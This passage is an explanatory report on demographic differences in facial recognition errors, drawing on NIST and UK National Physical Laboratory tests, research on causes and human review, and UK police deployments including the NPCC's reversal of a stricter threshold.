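In June 2026, Grother showed results for a 2023 algorithm from Innovatrics. It falsely matched about one in 16,000 pairs of Polish men aged 20 to 35, one in 200 pairs of Kenyan women aged 20 or under, and one in 72 pairs of Nigerian women over 65, more than 200 times the rate for the Polish men. Biometric Update lists Innovatrics among the most accurate developers in NIST's tests. An accurate algorithm is not necessarily fair, even if the fairest algorithms are among the most accurate.

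NIST now also publishes demographic results for identification. *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard*, last updated in December 2025, describes a test that searches for matches to about 858,000 visa-quality photographs in a gallery of about 728,000 border photographs. The test covers men and women from Eastern Europe, West Africa, East Asia and South Asia, but does not consider age. NIST sets each algorithm's threshold so that about 2 of every 1,000 searches for Eastern European women who are not in the gallery return a false positive.

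At that threshold, one algorithm falsely matched East Asian women in roughly 400 of every 1,000 searches, about 200 times the rate for Eastern European women. With another algorithm, no group's rate was more than three times that of Eastern European women, or about 6 in 1,000. The gallery contained over three times as many East Asian women as Eastern European women, which created more chances for a false match, but this explains only a small part of the 200-fold difference.

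According to NIST, leading algorithms are very accurate, but their error rates generally still differ between demographic groups. NIST adds that some developers have dealt with the problem since 2019.

Age also affects misses, because faces change. Grother reported a test of a 2024 Clearview AI algorithm on people whose gallery photographs dated from their early teens. Given photographs taken ten years later, the algorithm missed 15.5 percent of the women and 22.3 percent of the men. Some other algorithms did much better.

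### The software behind the UK's Police National Database

NIST's tests compare developers but do not show how a particular police force's system performs. The UK's Home Office commissioned a test of the software, made by the German company Cognitec, that British police were using to search the Police National Database. The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) reports the results.

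The laboratory used photographs of 401 volunteers, recruited from agencies for actors and extras and from police cadets. It searched for them in a gallery of about 180,000 custody images, with about 30,000 for each sex in each of three ethnic groups (Asian, Black and white). The gallery contained an image of the volunteer in 3,513 searches and did not in 3,914.

With no threshold, the software ranked the right person first in 3,510 of the 3,513 searches, which left too few errors to reveal differences between groups. The differences appeared when the laboratory applied thresholds and searched for people who were not in the gallery. The table converts the laboratory's percentages into the number of searches per 1,000 that returned at least one wrong person.

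| Person searched for | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 0 | 2 | 27 | 131 | 326 |
| White | 0 | 0 | 0.4 | 24 | 116 |
| Asian | 0 | 2 | 40 | 186 | 437 |
| Black | 0 | 6 | 55 | 237 | 510 |
| White men | 0 | 0 | 0 | 16 | 84 |
| White women | 0 | 0 | 1 | 32 | 149 |
| Asian men | 0 | 4 | 53 | 158 | 386 |
| Asian women | 0 | 0 | 30 | 209 | 480 |
| Black men | 0 | 0 | 4 | 62 | 268 |
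| Black women | 0 | 12 | 99 | 385 | 716 |
| Aged 12–20 | 0 | 3 | 33 | 135 | 338 |
| Aged 21–29 | 0 | 7 | 52 | 200 | 445 |
| Aged 30–41 | 0 | 0 | 22 | 152 | 369 |
| Aged 42–76 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 39 | 157 |

At 0.80, the error rate was 0.04 percent for white people, 4.0 percent for Asian people and 5.5 percent for Black people. Nearly all the errors for Black people involved women, so the combined rate understates the rate for Black women, which was 9.9 percent, compared with 0.4 percent for Black men.

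At this threshold, the rate for Black people is nearly 140 times the rate for white people, but that ratio is very imprecise because the white rate is apparently based on a single wrong result in roughly 1,600 searches. One more or one fewer would change the ratio greatly. The rate for Black women, based on 60 volunteers, could plausibly be from 5 to 15 percent. It is much more certain that a difference exists, since chance alone would produce one this large less than once in 1,000 tests.

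At lower thresholds, the ratio of the error rate for Black people to that for white people falls, to about ten at 0.75 and four at 0.70. But the absolute gap grows, from 55 extra wrong results per 1,000 searches to 213 at 0.75 and 394 at 0.70. The lower thresholds matter because British police forces chose to search at a lower setting.

The strictest threshold, 0.90, eliminated false positives but made the software miss more people who were in the gallery. It found 97.9 percent of Asian people, 91.3 percent of white people and 86.9 percent of Black people; among Black men, it found 83.0 percent. These misses may help a guilty person escape, which would harm the victim.

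A threshold of 0.85 looks like a much better compromise than 0.80. With the higher threshold, the system found 16 fewer people per 1,000 searches for someone in the gallery, but wrong results per 1,000 searches fell from 27 to 2 overall, and from 99 to 12 for Black women. The deployer could make this change without Cognitec's help, although the increase in missed suspects would probably be larger with poor photographs.

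#### Who appears on the list

A false positive in a retrospective search usually puts at risk someone in the gallery whom the software wrongly suggests as a possible suspect, rather than the person in the CCTV still. The National Physical Laboratory therefore also examined who these wrong candidates were.

When the laboratory searched for equal numbers of people from each of the six groups at a threshold of 0.70, Black women made up 37 percent of the top-ranked wrong candidates and white men 4 percent. The laboratory then reweighted the searches to match arrest figures. Black women accounted for about 1 percent of those arrests but 9 percent of the wrong candidates. Asian men accounted for 7 percent of the arrests and 27 percent of the wrong candidates, and white men for 69 percent and 29 percent.

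The laboratory concludes that the choice of whom to search for can affect fairness more than the algorithm's bias does. Its figures support this: reweighting the searches reduced Black women's share from 37 to 9 percent, though that is still far above their share of the searches.

Part of that excess comes from the design of the test. The gallery had as many Black women as white men, which a police gallery almost certainly does not, so the software had unusually many chances to pick a Black woman. But the Police National Database is about 90 times larger than the test gallery, which would tend to raise false positives for everyone at a given threshold. The software performed very differently across groups in the test, but we cannot work out from the results how many Black women police searches wrongly put forward.

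### How Idemia, NEC and Corsight compare

The Home Office plans to use an algorithm from Idemia for its new facial matching service. The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm* (2025) repeated the test with the same volunteers and almost the same gallery. The highest score for a wrong person was 3051, and the lowest for a right person was 3981. Any threshold between these scores gave no false positives and no misses for any group.

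An algorithm that makes no errors in a test looks fair because there are no errors to compare between groups. A more demanding test is to lower the threshold until the algorithm makes mistakes, then see whom they affect. The next table gives the results of this test, again as wrong results per 1,000 searches for people who are not in the gallery.

| Person searched for | Cognitec at 0.80 | Idemia at 2212 | Idemia at 2010 |
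|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 27 | 20 | 50 |
| White | 0.4 | 15 | 35 |
| Asian | 40 | 24 | 63 |
| Black | 55 | 24 | 66 |
| Black men | 4 | 8 | 36 |
| Black women | 99 | 38 | 91 |

Idemia's system had a similar overall error rate to Cognitec's, but its errors were spread much more evenly across groups. Black women still had the highest error rate, though the differences by race and sex were not statistically significant. However, a sample with only 60 Black women can easily miss a real difference. The laboratory counts a system as equitable if the differences are not statistically significant, so a system can pass more easily in a smaller test.

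Very strict thresholds also made the software miss some groups more often than others. When the laboratory set the threshold for Idemia's algorithm so high that the algorithm found only 95 percent of people overall, it found 90.2 percent of Black women and 98.3 percent of Asian men. There would be little reason to use such a strict setting with photographs this good.

Idemia has done well in NIST's tests too. In 2019, Grother and colleagues detected no demographic differences in false positives for its identification algorithm. Biometric Update's *Idemia claims fairest facial verification among most accurate algorithms* reports the company's claim that a later one-to-one algorithm was more than twice as fair as its 20 most accurate competitors.

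NEC also did well in the 2019 study. Grother and colleagues listed its NEC-3 algorithm among the exceptions to the usual demographic differences in identification, and called it the most accurate they had evaluated on many measures. The UK laboratory's volunteers were originally photographed in 2022 so that it could evaluate NEC's NeoFace software. These results apply only to the versions tested, however, and NEC's 2014 algorithm did badly in the John Lennon example.

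Corsight's results show how a company can choose a flattering comparison. In 2022, it announced that its algorithm had equal false match rates for men and women across the Black and white test groups. Yet Biometric Update reported that, on NIST's measure, the algorithm's false match rate for the worst-affected group was 20.63 times the geometric mean. Both could be true, because NIST's measure covers more regions and age groups than Corsight's claim.

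### Have the best algorithms closed the gap?

Defenders of the technology emphasised the exceptions in the 2019 study. ITIF's *The Critics Were Wrong*, published the following month, argued that the best algorithms were "neither racist nor sexist". It noted that some identification algorithms had undetectable differences, and that most algorithms had lower miss rates for Black men than for white men.

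ITIF was right that unequal error rates in facial recognition are avoidable, and Idemia's later results strengthen that case. They also weaken the argument for banning the technology because it will always misidentify some races more often, but they don't affect the argument for a ban based on surveillance concerns.

The error rates people face depend on which algorithm the police or a shop has bought, which may not be one of the best, and on the threshold the buyer has chosen. In 2019, NIST advised system owners to know their own algorithm and, ideally, to test it on their own photographs. Nearly six years later, the software behind the UK's main police image database still had large differences in error rates between groups at some of the thresholds the laboratory tested.

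By 2019 other companies had built algorithms with similar error rates for every group, which makes it harder for Cognitec to argue that its product reflected the limits of the science. The difference between the products was due at least partly to what developers worked on and what governments bought.

The dual-use defence does not address these errors or those in the commercial audits, because both can occur without misuse. Even when an officer searches for a robbery suspect in good faith, Black women in the gallery face a higher risk of a false match than white men. NIST recommends that deployers set the match threshold based on the group with the most false positives rather than the developer's average.

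Better algorithms will not prevent every harm either. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* cites wrongful arrests in which police acted on a bad match despite obvious evidence against it. A lower false positive rate would make such cases rarer, but officers could still fail to check a match against other evidence.

### What laboratory photographs leave out

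The volunteers in the UK tests mostly faced the camera, in focus, with about 200 pixels between their eyes. Some wore sunglasses or hats, and the lighting varied, but none of the pictures resembled a blurred CCTV still. NIST's 2019 study also used no surveillance video or photographs from the internet.

Critics say NIST's test photographs are too ideal. NIST accepts that it cannot reproduce every defect in real pictures, but says large differences in false positives occur even with good portraits. Poor photographs may increase or reduce those differences, depending on the algorithm, and NIST says researchers have yet to establish the full pattern. The effect on misses is clearer. Underexposure can make darker-skinned people harder to recognise, and a camera at the wrong height can do the same for tall people.

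This reply addresses the suggestion that bad photography causes the demographic differences, but not the worry that the tests understate overall error rates in police work. Grother himself showed that an image of only 32 by 24 pixels can produce a high similarity score with a photo of a different person. He listed both low resolution and demographic effects as causes of false positives in live identification.

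He also said that face search will succeed "100% of the time" if the algorithm is a recent leading one, the gallery contains a reasonably recent picture of the right person, and the submitted photo is unmanipulated and has only limited quality problems. He made exceptions, including for twins. Police can choose the algorithm, but they often have to use whatever photograph they have, and they usually do not know whether the culprit is in the gallery.

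## Experiments on why errors differ and whether human checks catch them

Researchers have tested two defences of the software that people who accept these test results can still make. The first is that the unequal errors come from outside the software, for instance from bad lighting. Researchers found that outside factors explain much of the difference in misses between groups but less of the difference in false matches. The second is that a responsible user will notice the software's mistakes, as the analyst at the Oregon sheriff's office believed. Human reviewers catch many false matches but let a worrying share through.

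### Training data

The usual explanation for unequal errors is that developers trained the software on too few women or people of colour. Kevin Bowyer's group at the University of Notre Dame and Michael King's at the Florida Institute of Technology have tested this and several other explanations. *Exploring Causes of Demographic Variations In Face Recognition Accuracy* (2023) summarises their work.

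Albiero and colleagues trained the same network from scratch on each of five image collections that differed only in the share of women. Each collection had about 1.9 million images of about 22,500 people. They tested each trained network on US mugshots, holding the false match rate at one in 100,000. The table gives the percentage of same-person pairs that each network failed to match.

| Women in the training data | White men | White women | Black men | Black women |
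|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.50 | 5.06 | 0.19 | 2.12 |
| 25% | 0.79 | 3.49 | 0.22 | 1.42 |
| 50% | 0.76 | 2.55 | 0.28 | 1.56 |
| 75% | 1.41 | 2.43 | 0.57 | 1.15 |
| 100% | 9.09 | 2.29 | 5.21 | 1.65 |

The full collection was about 27 percent women, so the second row is the closest to ordinary practice. Moving from that row to equal numbers of women and men closed about a third of the gap between white men and white women, and none of the gap between Black men and Black women. Leaving a group out did far more damage. *Frequency Matters* (2025) found the same for race. A network trained on an ethnically balanced collection was right on 92.9 percent of African pairs, compared with 80.3 percent for one trained without the African faces.

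Albiero's table does not show what happens to false matches when the same threshold applies to everyone. In an earlier experiment, the same group found that even after training on equal numbers of women and men, the scores for same-person and different-person pairs were closer together for women than for men, which makes false matches or missed matches more likely.

Balancing the training collection may not be enough to equalise false matches, plausibly because training rewards a network for telling apart the people in the collection but does not require strangers in every group to end up equally far apart. If one group's photographs show fewer distinguishing details, its members may stay closer together however many of them are included. A collection with equal numbers of men and women may also be unbalanced in age, region or picture quality.

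The 2023 overview goes further and suggests that women's faces are "inherently more similar" than men's, because women's photographs formed clusters sooner when the researchers grouped them by similarity. But the researchers measured similarity with ArcFace, a widely used open-source recognition network whose training data had more than twice as many men as women. The experiment therefore shows that ArcFace scores women's faces as more alike, which was already clear from its false match rates. The commercial algorithms with nearly equal error rates for women and men suggest that developers can do a good deal to reduce the difference.

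Reducing racial differences in errors may lower overall accuracy. *SynthFaces* (2026) trained a network on a demographically balanced collection of computer-generated faces. The network averaged 1.10 on a measure of racial inequality in misses, where 1 means parity, compared with 1.53 for a network trained on another synthetic collection, but its overall accuracy was lower. Large differences in false matches also persist. One system in *Demographic bias and likelihood-ratio calibration in forensic face comparison* (2026) had a false match rate 8.7 times higher for Indian faces than for white ones.

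### Skin, light and hair

Two studies provide good evidence that dark skin alone, which news reports have often blamed for false matches, was not driving them in the two networks tested. To separate skin tone from other racial differences, Krishnapriya and colleagues studied only Black men. They compared pairs of strangers whom the software scored as very alike with typical pairs of strangers. If darker skin caused false matches, it should have been more common in the pairs scored as very alike. Three people rated the skin tone of each face on a six-point scale, and the ratings hardly differed between the two sets. A second study, which corrected the colours in the photographs and used six raters, had the same result. Almost none of the men had light skin, however, so the studies cannot rule out an effect across the full range of skin tones.

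Skin tone matters more for misses, because a camera receives less light from darker skin. The US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) tests cameras and algorithms together on volunteers at a facility in Maryland. Sirotin, a scientist there, described an experiment (2021) that combined one matching algorithm with 11 camera systems. People with lighter skin got higher scores when the algorithm compared two images of the same person, and skin lightness predicted these scores better than race did. The algorithm was the same throughout, so differences in the size of the effect must have come from the cameras.

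In 2022 the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) sent 575 volunteers past four camera systems and ran the pictures through ten matching algorithms, according to MeriTalk. Only nine of the 40 combinations reached the 95 percent identification target for every skin tone. Nextgov's *DHS tests show facial recognition tech has varied results, but gaining ground* (2023) attributes the differences to trouble getting good photographs of people with varying skin tones. An excellent algorithm can therefore still produce unequal results when used with the wrong camera. The choice of algorithm also matters. In a later DHS study, 57 percent of models gave lower same-person scores to people with darker skin, but the rest did not, according to Biometric Update's *Race, gender bias in matching algorithm remain*.

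Bad lighting can also put white people at a disadvantage. In the mugshots that Bowyer's and King's groups use, white women get lower scores than Black women when the software compares two photographs of the same person. In *Lights, Camera, Matching*, Pangelinan, Bezold and colleagues (2025) kept the software the same and selected photographs so that brightness varied equally within the pairs from each group. The gap between the groups' scores shrank by 24 percent for the 10,000 best-balanced pairs per group, and by 47 percent for the best 1,000. Selecting by how brightness was spread across the face reduced it by up to 58 percent. Many of the white women's pictures were so overexposed that facial detail had disappeared. Lighting seems to explain a substantial part of this gap, although the largest reductions come from small selections of pairs that may differ in other ways.

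Lighting can cause false matches as well. Photographs of two strangers are more likely to match if both are too dark or both are too bright. Wu, Albiero and colleagues (2022), in *Face Recognition Accuracy Across Demographics*, recommend adjusting the light for each person. Police can do this when they take a mugshot, but not when they collect a shop's CCTV footage.

Hairstyle had the clearest effect. Women's hair more often covers their ears and the sides of their faces. In most of the mugshots, the visible face filled 25 to 45 percent of a woman's picture and 45 to 70 percent of a man's. Albiero and colleagues masked every picture to the same area, then paired each woman's photograph with a man's that showed nearly the same parts of the face. With the software unchanged, women's miss rate fell to the men's level or slightly below it, among both Black and white people. Visible face area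 therefore accounted for essentially all of the difference in misses in those groups. Women still had more false matches. Matching men and women on the width, height or proportions of their faces made no noticeable difference to either error.

### The makeup of the gallery

The people in the gallery also affect who gets falsely matched, as with the arrest photos in the ACLU's test. Howard, Sirotin and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying the Extent to Which Race and Gender Features Determine Identity*, give the example of a mostly male most-wanted list, which puts men who are not on it at more risk of a false match than women. Shared race and sex accounted for about 10 percent of the variation in similarity scores, according to Biometric Update's *DHS suggests face biometrics bias reduction method, quantifies demographic effects*.

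The deployer contributes to this effect by choosing whose pictures go into the gallery, and the developer contributes by building software that counts shared sex and race as resemblance. The DHS researchers propose removing the features associated with sex and race, which only the developer can do.

The claim that bias comes from outside the tool is therefore about half right. Deployers usually choose the camera, the lighting and the gallery, and women's hairstyles, which also affect errors, are nobody's fault. But apart from the gallery, these factors mainly explain misses, whereas a wrongful arrest starts with a false match. NIST found large differences in false matches even with good portraits, which suggests that responsibility for them lies with the developers, who choose the training data and decide how much inequality to accept.

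### Reviewing a candidate list

Police and software companies often say that the software only produces leads and a person makes the decision. In *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software*, White, Dunn and colleagues (2015) tested how well people make that decision. They used software from Cognitec, which later supplied the UK's Police National Database, to search more than a million Australian passport photographs for the eight faces most like each applicant's. Participants had to say whether the applicant was among the eight and, if so, pick the right face. Half the sets of eight contained an earlier photograph of the applicant, often several years old.

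The 48 untrained people in the main experiment were right 47.6 percent of the time. The 24 passport officers who reviewed such lists at work did no better, at 48.1 percent, and those with more years of service were no more accurate. Answering "not there" every time would have scored 50 percent but missed every fraud.

Seven specialist examiners, who had more training and spent much of their day comparing faces, got 69.1 percent right. They picked the wrong person less often but overlooked the right one about as often as everybody else. White and colleagues could not tell whether training or natural ability made the difference. They suggest using tests to select staff, since individual scores ranged from 20 to 85 percent.

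Specialists with more time do much better. In a 2018 study by Phillips and colleagues, students had an error rate above 30 percent and the professional groups had rates below 10 percent, according to Route Fifty's *Combining the facial recognition decisions of humans and computers* (2018). The professionals could take months to decide. Even so, the newest algorithm in the study scored above the median examiner, according to the abstract reproduced in Neuroscience News' *Man Versus Machine*. An expert check is therefore worth having, but a quick look by an ordinary officer is not equivalent to one.

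Fraud was more common in the passport test than in real applications, of which only about one in 400 may be fraudulent. People tend to overlook things that are rare, so real checks may miss a larger share of fraud than the test found.

### Why lookalikes are harder

Two randomly chosen strangers are usually easy to tell apart, but when the culprit is not in the gallery, a search returns the strangers who look most like him. The reviewer then has to reject them by judging facial resemblance, which is much the same evidence the software used, so an alibi would be a more independent check.

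White and colleagues found signs of this effect. In earlier experiments, people erred about 30 percent of the time with sets of ten faces that researchers had chosen from small collections. Participants made many more errors with the passport lists. Ageing explains some of the difference, but not the errors on lists that did not contain the applicant, since those lists had no old photograph of the applicant to recognise. Participants also did slightly worse on white applicants than on others. White and colleagues suggest this is because about three-quarters of Australian passport holders are white, which gives the software more white lookalikes to choose from.

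Argueta, Bowyer and colleagues (2026), in *What Happens to Accuracy When Photo Lineups Contain Non-Mated Rank-One Images*, varied the size of the gallery. They asked 104 students to learn a man's face from several photographs and then look for him in a line-up of six. In the line-ups that tested gallery size, he was absent, and one of the six was the closest lookalike that ArcFace had found in a gallery of 500, 5,000 or about 24,000 mugshots. The other five faces stayed the same, and all the men were Black.

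| Gallery searched | Picked the lookalike | Picked each other face, on average | Picked nobody (correct) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 8.2% | 6.4% | 59.6% |
| 5,000 | 8.7% | 6.8% | 57.2% |
| 24,000 | 20.2% | 8.5% | 37.5% |

With the smallest gallery, students were only slightly more likely to pick the lookalike than anyone else in the line-up. With the largest, they picked him more than twice as often as the average other face. Police galleries can be a thousand times larger than that. The experiment used only eight target faces, so the exact percentages are uncertain. Argueta and colleagues also report that larger galleries made students more confident in their wrong choices, but this evidence is weaker, because confidence was not significantly higher after the largest search than after the smallest.

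Better software can make the reviewer's job harder. In *Detection of false positives by human reviewers*, Edakoth, Howard and colleagues (2026) showed 801 untrained reviewers pairs of photographs that commercial algorithms had wrongly matched as the same person. The photographs were clear and frontal, and the reviewers had no time limit and did not know what the software had decided. They wrongly accepted 8.5 percent of the pairs that would pass only a fairly loose threshold, with a false match rate between one in 1,000 and one in 10,000, and 21 percent of the pairs that would pass a threshold set at one in 100,000.

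A strict threshold still prevents far more errors than a loose one, although the false matches that remain are the ones reviewers are least likely to catch. In a million comparisons between strangers, a threshold set at a false match rate of one in 1,000 produces about 1,000 false matches, and reviewers with these error rates would accept roughly 90 of them. At one in 100,000, it produces about ten, and they would accept about two.

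At the strictest setting, reviewers' error rates differed nearly twofold among four algorithms of similar accuracy. The developer's algorithm therefore affects how well the deployer's human review works. Edakoth and colleagues recommend that buyers test for this effect, which standard accuracy tests do not measure.

Human review can remove errors without removing bias. If reviewers catch 80 percent of false matches in every group, each group is left with a fifth as many, but a group that began with ten times as many as another still has ten times as many. To close the gap, reviewers would have to be much better at telling apart faces in the group the software confuses most than faces in other groups. People are generally worse at telling apart faces of a race they have seen less often, so some reviewers may widen the gap.

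### Deferring to the computer

In practice, a reviewer usually knows that the software has reported a match. Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin (2020), in *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition*, gave 376 volunteers 12 difficult pairs of faces and analysed the answers of 343. Some volunteers saw only the faces. Others also saw a label, "same person" or "different people", which they believed came from a computer or another human. Each pair was labelled "same person" for half of the volunteers who saw labels and "different people" for the other half, so the labels contained no useful information.

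Without a label, volunteers wrongly accepted 19 percent of the pairs that showed two different people. They accepted 25 percent when the pairs were labelled "same" and 17 percent when they were labelled "different". Volunteers could tell faces apart about as well with labels as without, but a "same" label made them accept a weaker resemblance as a match. They also accepted more true matches, so their overall accuracy hardly changed.

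The effect was moderate, since volunteers still rejected three-quarters of the false matches labelled "same". It was no larger when they thought a computer had made the decision. The danger may therefore come more from a general reluctance to contradict an earlier answer than from a particular trust in computers. If so, asking a second officer to confirm the first one's match would have the same weakness.

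Other experiments suggest that people are not selective enough about when they defer to the software. *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task* describes Fysh and Bindemann's finding that participants followed on-screen labels even when told to ignore them, and reports that people rely on the software more when hurried. In *Simulated AFRS as decision-aids in face matching*, Carragher and Hancock (2022) found that a simulated system improved people's accuracy, but people and the system together did worse than the system alone. Participants often failed to correct its mistakes, even on pairs that most people find easy, and overruled many of its correct answers.

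Reviewers may not notice that they are deferring to the algorithm. *COVID-19 masks increase the influence of face recognition algorithm decisions* found that when the faces wore masks, people became less accurate and followed the algorithm more, but remained just as confident. An officer's sincere statement that he checked the match himself is therefore weak evidence that he would have reached the same conclusion without the software.

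Deployers can reduce this problem with a procedure that Howard and colleagues describe, in which the examiner decides without seeing the algorithm's answer and a third person combines the two judgements. This does not help with lookalikes, because the software still chooses which faces the examiner sees.

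## What happened when police and shops used it

Experiments can measure how often a reviewer accepts a false match, but not how often police stop an innocent person because of one. That depends on the cameras, watchlists, settings and habits of a particular force or shop. Much of the evidence comes from these forces and shops, which tend to count arrests more carefully than wrong leads.

### Live facial recognition in London

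The Metropolitan Police (the Met) held ten trials of live facial recognition between 2016 and 2019, using software from NEC. The Met let the criminologist Pete Fussey and the human rights lawyer Daragh Murray, both then at the University of Essex, watch the last six from the control room and the street. Their *Independent Report on the London Metropolitan Police Service's Trial of Live Facial Recognition Technology* (2019) assessed 42 matches. Officers dismissed 16 of these as not credible and tried to stop the people in the other 26, but lost four in the crowd. Of the 22 people they stopped, 14 were the wrong person.

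Only eight of the 42 matches had proved correct, so Sky News reported that the software was wrong 81 percent of the time. The Met replied that the software made an error about once in every 1,000 faces. Both figures could be correct, because Sky News divided the errors by the number of alerts, while the Met divided them by the number of faces scanned. The 81 percent figure is slightly unfair, since it counts the matches for four people who got away as errors.

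Even if all 16 matches that officers dismissed were false, the officers caught only 16 of 30 false matches. Fussey and Murray described a presumption that officers should act on the software's suggestions. They also found that watchlists were out of date, so officers could correctly identify someone and still stop them over a case the courts had already dealt with.

The Met's results have improved a lot since then. The figure mentioned earlier, ten false alerts in about three million scans, or one per 300,000 faces, comes from its annual report for September 2024 to September 2025. None of the ten led to an arrest, according to the BBC's *'No arrests from false facial recognition alerts'*. The cameras led to 962 arrests, and more than a quarter were of people involved in violence against women and girls, according to the Metropolitan Police's *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital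 safer* (2025). The figures for the calendar year 2025 are similar. SE Londoner's *Live facial recognition* reports 3.5 million faces and 1,010 arrests, and the Metropolitan Police's *Met wins judicial review over use of Live Facial Recognition* reports 12 false alerts.

Other live deployments have had equally few false alerts but very different numbers of arrests. In Croydon, in south London, the Met tested cameras fixed to lampposts and similar structures for six months. Over 470,000 people passed them, and police made 173 arrests, according to SC Media's *London police to expand live facial recognition use* (2026). The Met said there was one false alert, but had not released its full evaluation when Statewatch's *England police use of facial recognition technology growing rapidly* examined the claim. Liang (2026) reported in *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial* that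 the British Transport Police spent £320,000 on a trial that scanned more than 500,000 faces and led directly to no arrests. Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026) gives the totals from a five-month trial by police in Western Australia. Civil Liberties Australia disputes how the police calculated the error rate.

| Deployment | Faces scanned | False alerts | Arrests |
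|---|---|---|---|
| Met, September 2024 to September 2025 | Over 3 million | 10 | 962 |
| Met, Croydon pilot | Over 470,000 | 1 | 173 |
| British Transport Police trial | Over 500,000 | 1 | 0 |
| Western Australia trial | 1,380,882 | 9 | 122 |

Eight of the Met's ten false alerts involved Black people. The force called the sample very small and said the imbalance was not statistically significant. Ten cases are too few to measure a difference precisely, but the claim about significance is doubtful. Black people make up about 13.5 percent of London's population, and probably more in some of the places where the Met uses the cameras. If they were 30 percent of the people scanned, eight or more of the ten false alerts would involve them by chance less than twice in 1,000 times. The result would be unremarkable only if nearly half the people scanned were Black.

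The algorithm may not be the only cause. SE Londoner reports that the cameras disproportionately flag Black Londoners overall, which suggests that the watchlists contain many Black people. As with the arrest photos in the ACLU's test, that would put Black passers-by at greater risk of a false match even if the algorithm were unbiased.

The annual figures also leave out people on the watchlist who walked past the cameras without causing an alert, and nobody knows how many there were. More than half of the 2,067 correct alerts did not lead to an arrest, and campaigners at Big Brother Watch (2025) objected that most of the people flagged were not wanted for arrest. Police can still use those alerts to check, for example, whether a registered sex offender is obeying a court order, but "wanted criminals" does not accurately describe everyone on the list.

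### The same error rate in two crowds

How far an officer should trust an alert depends on what share of the crowd is on the watchlist, as well as on the software. Suppose five people on the watchlist are in a crowd of 10,000, and the software recognises four of them. Suppose it also wrongly flags one in 1,000 of everyone else, the rate the Met gave for its early trials. The officers would get four correct alerts and about ten false ones. If the same five people were in a crowd of 100,000, there would still be four correct alerts, but about 100 false ones.

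| | Crowd of 10,000 | Crowd of 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct alerts | 4 | 4 |
| False alerts at 1 in 1,000 | 10 | 100 |
| Share of alerts that are false | 71% | 96% |
| False alerts at 1 in 300,000 | 0.03 | 0.3 |
| Share of alerts that are false | 0.8% | 8% |

The last two rows use the Met's more recent rate. At that rate, most alerts are correct in both crowds, so the old objection that live facial recognition is nearly always wrong no longer holds for London. But an alert is still about nine times as likely to be false in the larger crowd, even though the software is the same.

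Whoever deploys the system controls much of this by deciding where to put the cameras and whom to put on the watchlist. The Met's annual figures show nearly seven correct alerts per 10,000 faces, so London's streets resemble the smaller crowd. In the rail trial, false alerts were about as rare as the Met's, but half a million scans led to no arrests.

### How UK police returned to a setting they knew was biased

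British police have been able to search the Police National Database by face since 2014, and it now holds more than 19 million custody photos. In December 2025 the Home Office published the National Physical Laboratory's finding that, at some settings, the software wrongly suggested Black and Asian people as matches far more often than white people. The Home Office said it had acted on the findings. According to documents described by Wilding and Boffey in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, police forces had lobbied to use the biased software.

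In September 2024, police chiefs learned from a review by the same laboratory that the system was more likely to suggest the wrong person when the probe image showed a woman, a Black person or someone aged 40 or under. The National Police Chiefs' Council (NPCC), which coordinates the forces, ordered a higher threshold, which greatly reduced the bias. The share of searches returning a possible match then fell from 56 percent to 14 percent. Forces complained that "a once effective tactic" now gave results "of limited benefit", and the NPCC reversed its decision the following month.

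The forces had a real concern, because a strict threshold misses some culprits, especially when investigators have only a blurred picture. Judging that concern requires knowing how many of the lost leads were right, but the NPCC documents, as Wilding and Boffey describe them, don't give that figure. In laboratory tests, a stricter threshold removed most of the wrong candidates and few of the right ones, but the photographs were much clearer than typical CCTV.

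Scottish figures suggest that many leads are unproductive. The Scottish Biometrics Commissioner's *Joint assurance review retrospective facial search* counted 81 positive matches in 4,006 searches, or 2 percent. That total combines the Police National Database with a separate database of child abuse images, and Scottish practice may differ, so the rate is only a rough guide, but it is far below 56 percent.

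Outsiders could not comment on the decision because they did not know about it. Emily Keaney, deputy commissioner at the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, said her office had heard of the bias only the week before the Home Office published the results. She called this disappointing, given her office's regular contact with the Home Office and the police (ICO, *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report*, 2025). The Home Office and the NPCC refused to tell Wilding and Boffey which threshold the forces were now using.

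This episode is hard to describe as the misuse of a neutral tool. The police chose the looser setting after learning whom it would affect, so they deserve a good deal of the blame. But with Cognitec's algorithm, that choice brought a large racial disparity. Idemia's algorithm had made no errors for any group at some settings in the laboratory's test. A force with that software might still have needed a loose threshold for bad photographs, but it would have had much less reason to accept such a disparity to get more leads.

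The disparity cannot be divided into a share caused by the algorithm and a share caused by the threshold, because it depended on both. At the strictest setting the laboratory tested, Cognitec's software returned no wrong candidates for any group. At a loose setting, an even-handed algorithm would have returned many wrong candidates but spread them across all groups. Black women faced so many more false matches because the software was biased and the police chose a setting that exposed the bias. Correcting either one would have removed most of the disparity, so the developer and the police both have reason to act and neither has an excuse. The Home Office shares the responsibility because it kept the system in use for more than a year after its own laboratory review.

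Fussey told the reporters that the episode made him wonder if the technology is useful only to people who will tolerate its biases. Idemia's results suggest otherwise, at least with good photographs. The Home Office said in late 2025 that it had bought a replacement algorithm with no statistically significant bias and expected to start using it in 2026.

Nobody knows how many people the looser setting harmed. According to the NPCC documents, forces had reported no wrongful arrests resulting from a search of the database by November 2025. But nobody had counted the people officers questioned after a wrong match. The Home Office answered that trained officers carefully review the results before taking any action. It wrote in its *Summary accuracy and equitability evaluation of Cognitec FaceVACS DBScan ID v55* that the police were confident their training and procedures protected the public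 from the bias. It also asked the police inspectorate to check.

### What the inspectors found

The inspectorate, HMICFRS, published its report on retrospective facial recognition in November 2026. The inspectors found that some investigators did not know a match was intelligence rather than evidence, and that they had to make further enquiries before acting on it. Others knew but did not always make enough enquiries. In a small number of cases, officers "relied too heavily" on the results and took inappropriate action, as Bot Mutiny reports from the Guardian's coverage. The inspectors also found that:

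- the algorithm was still more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities;
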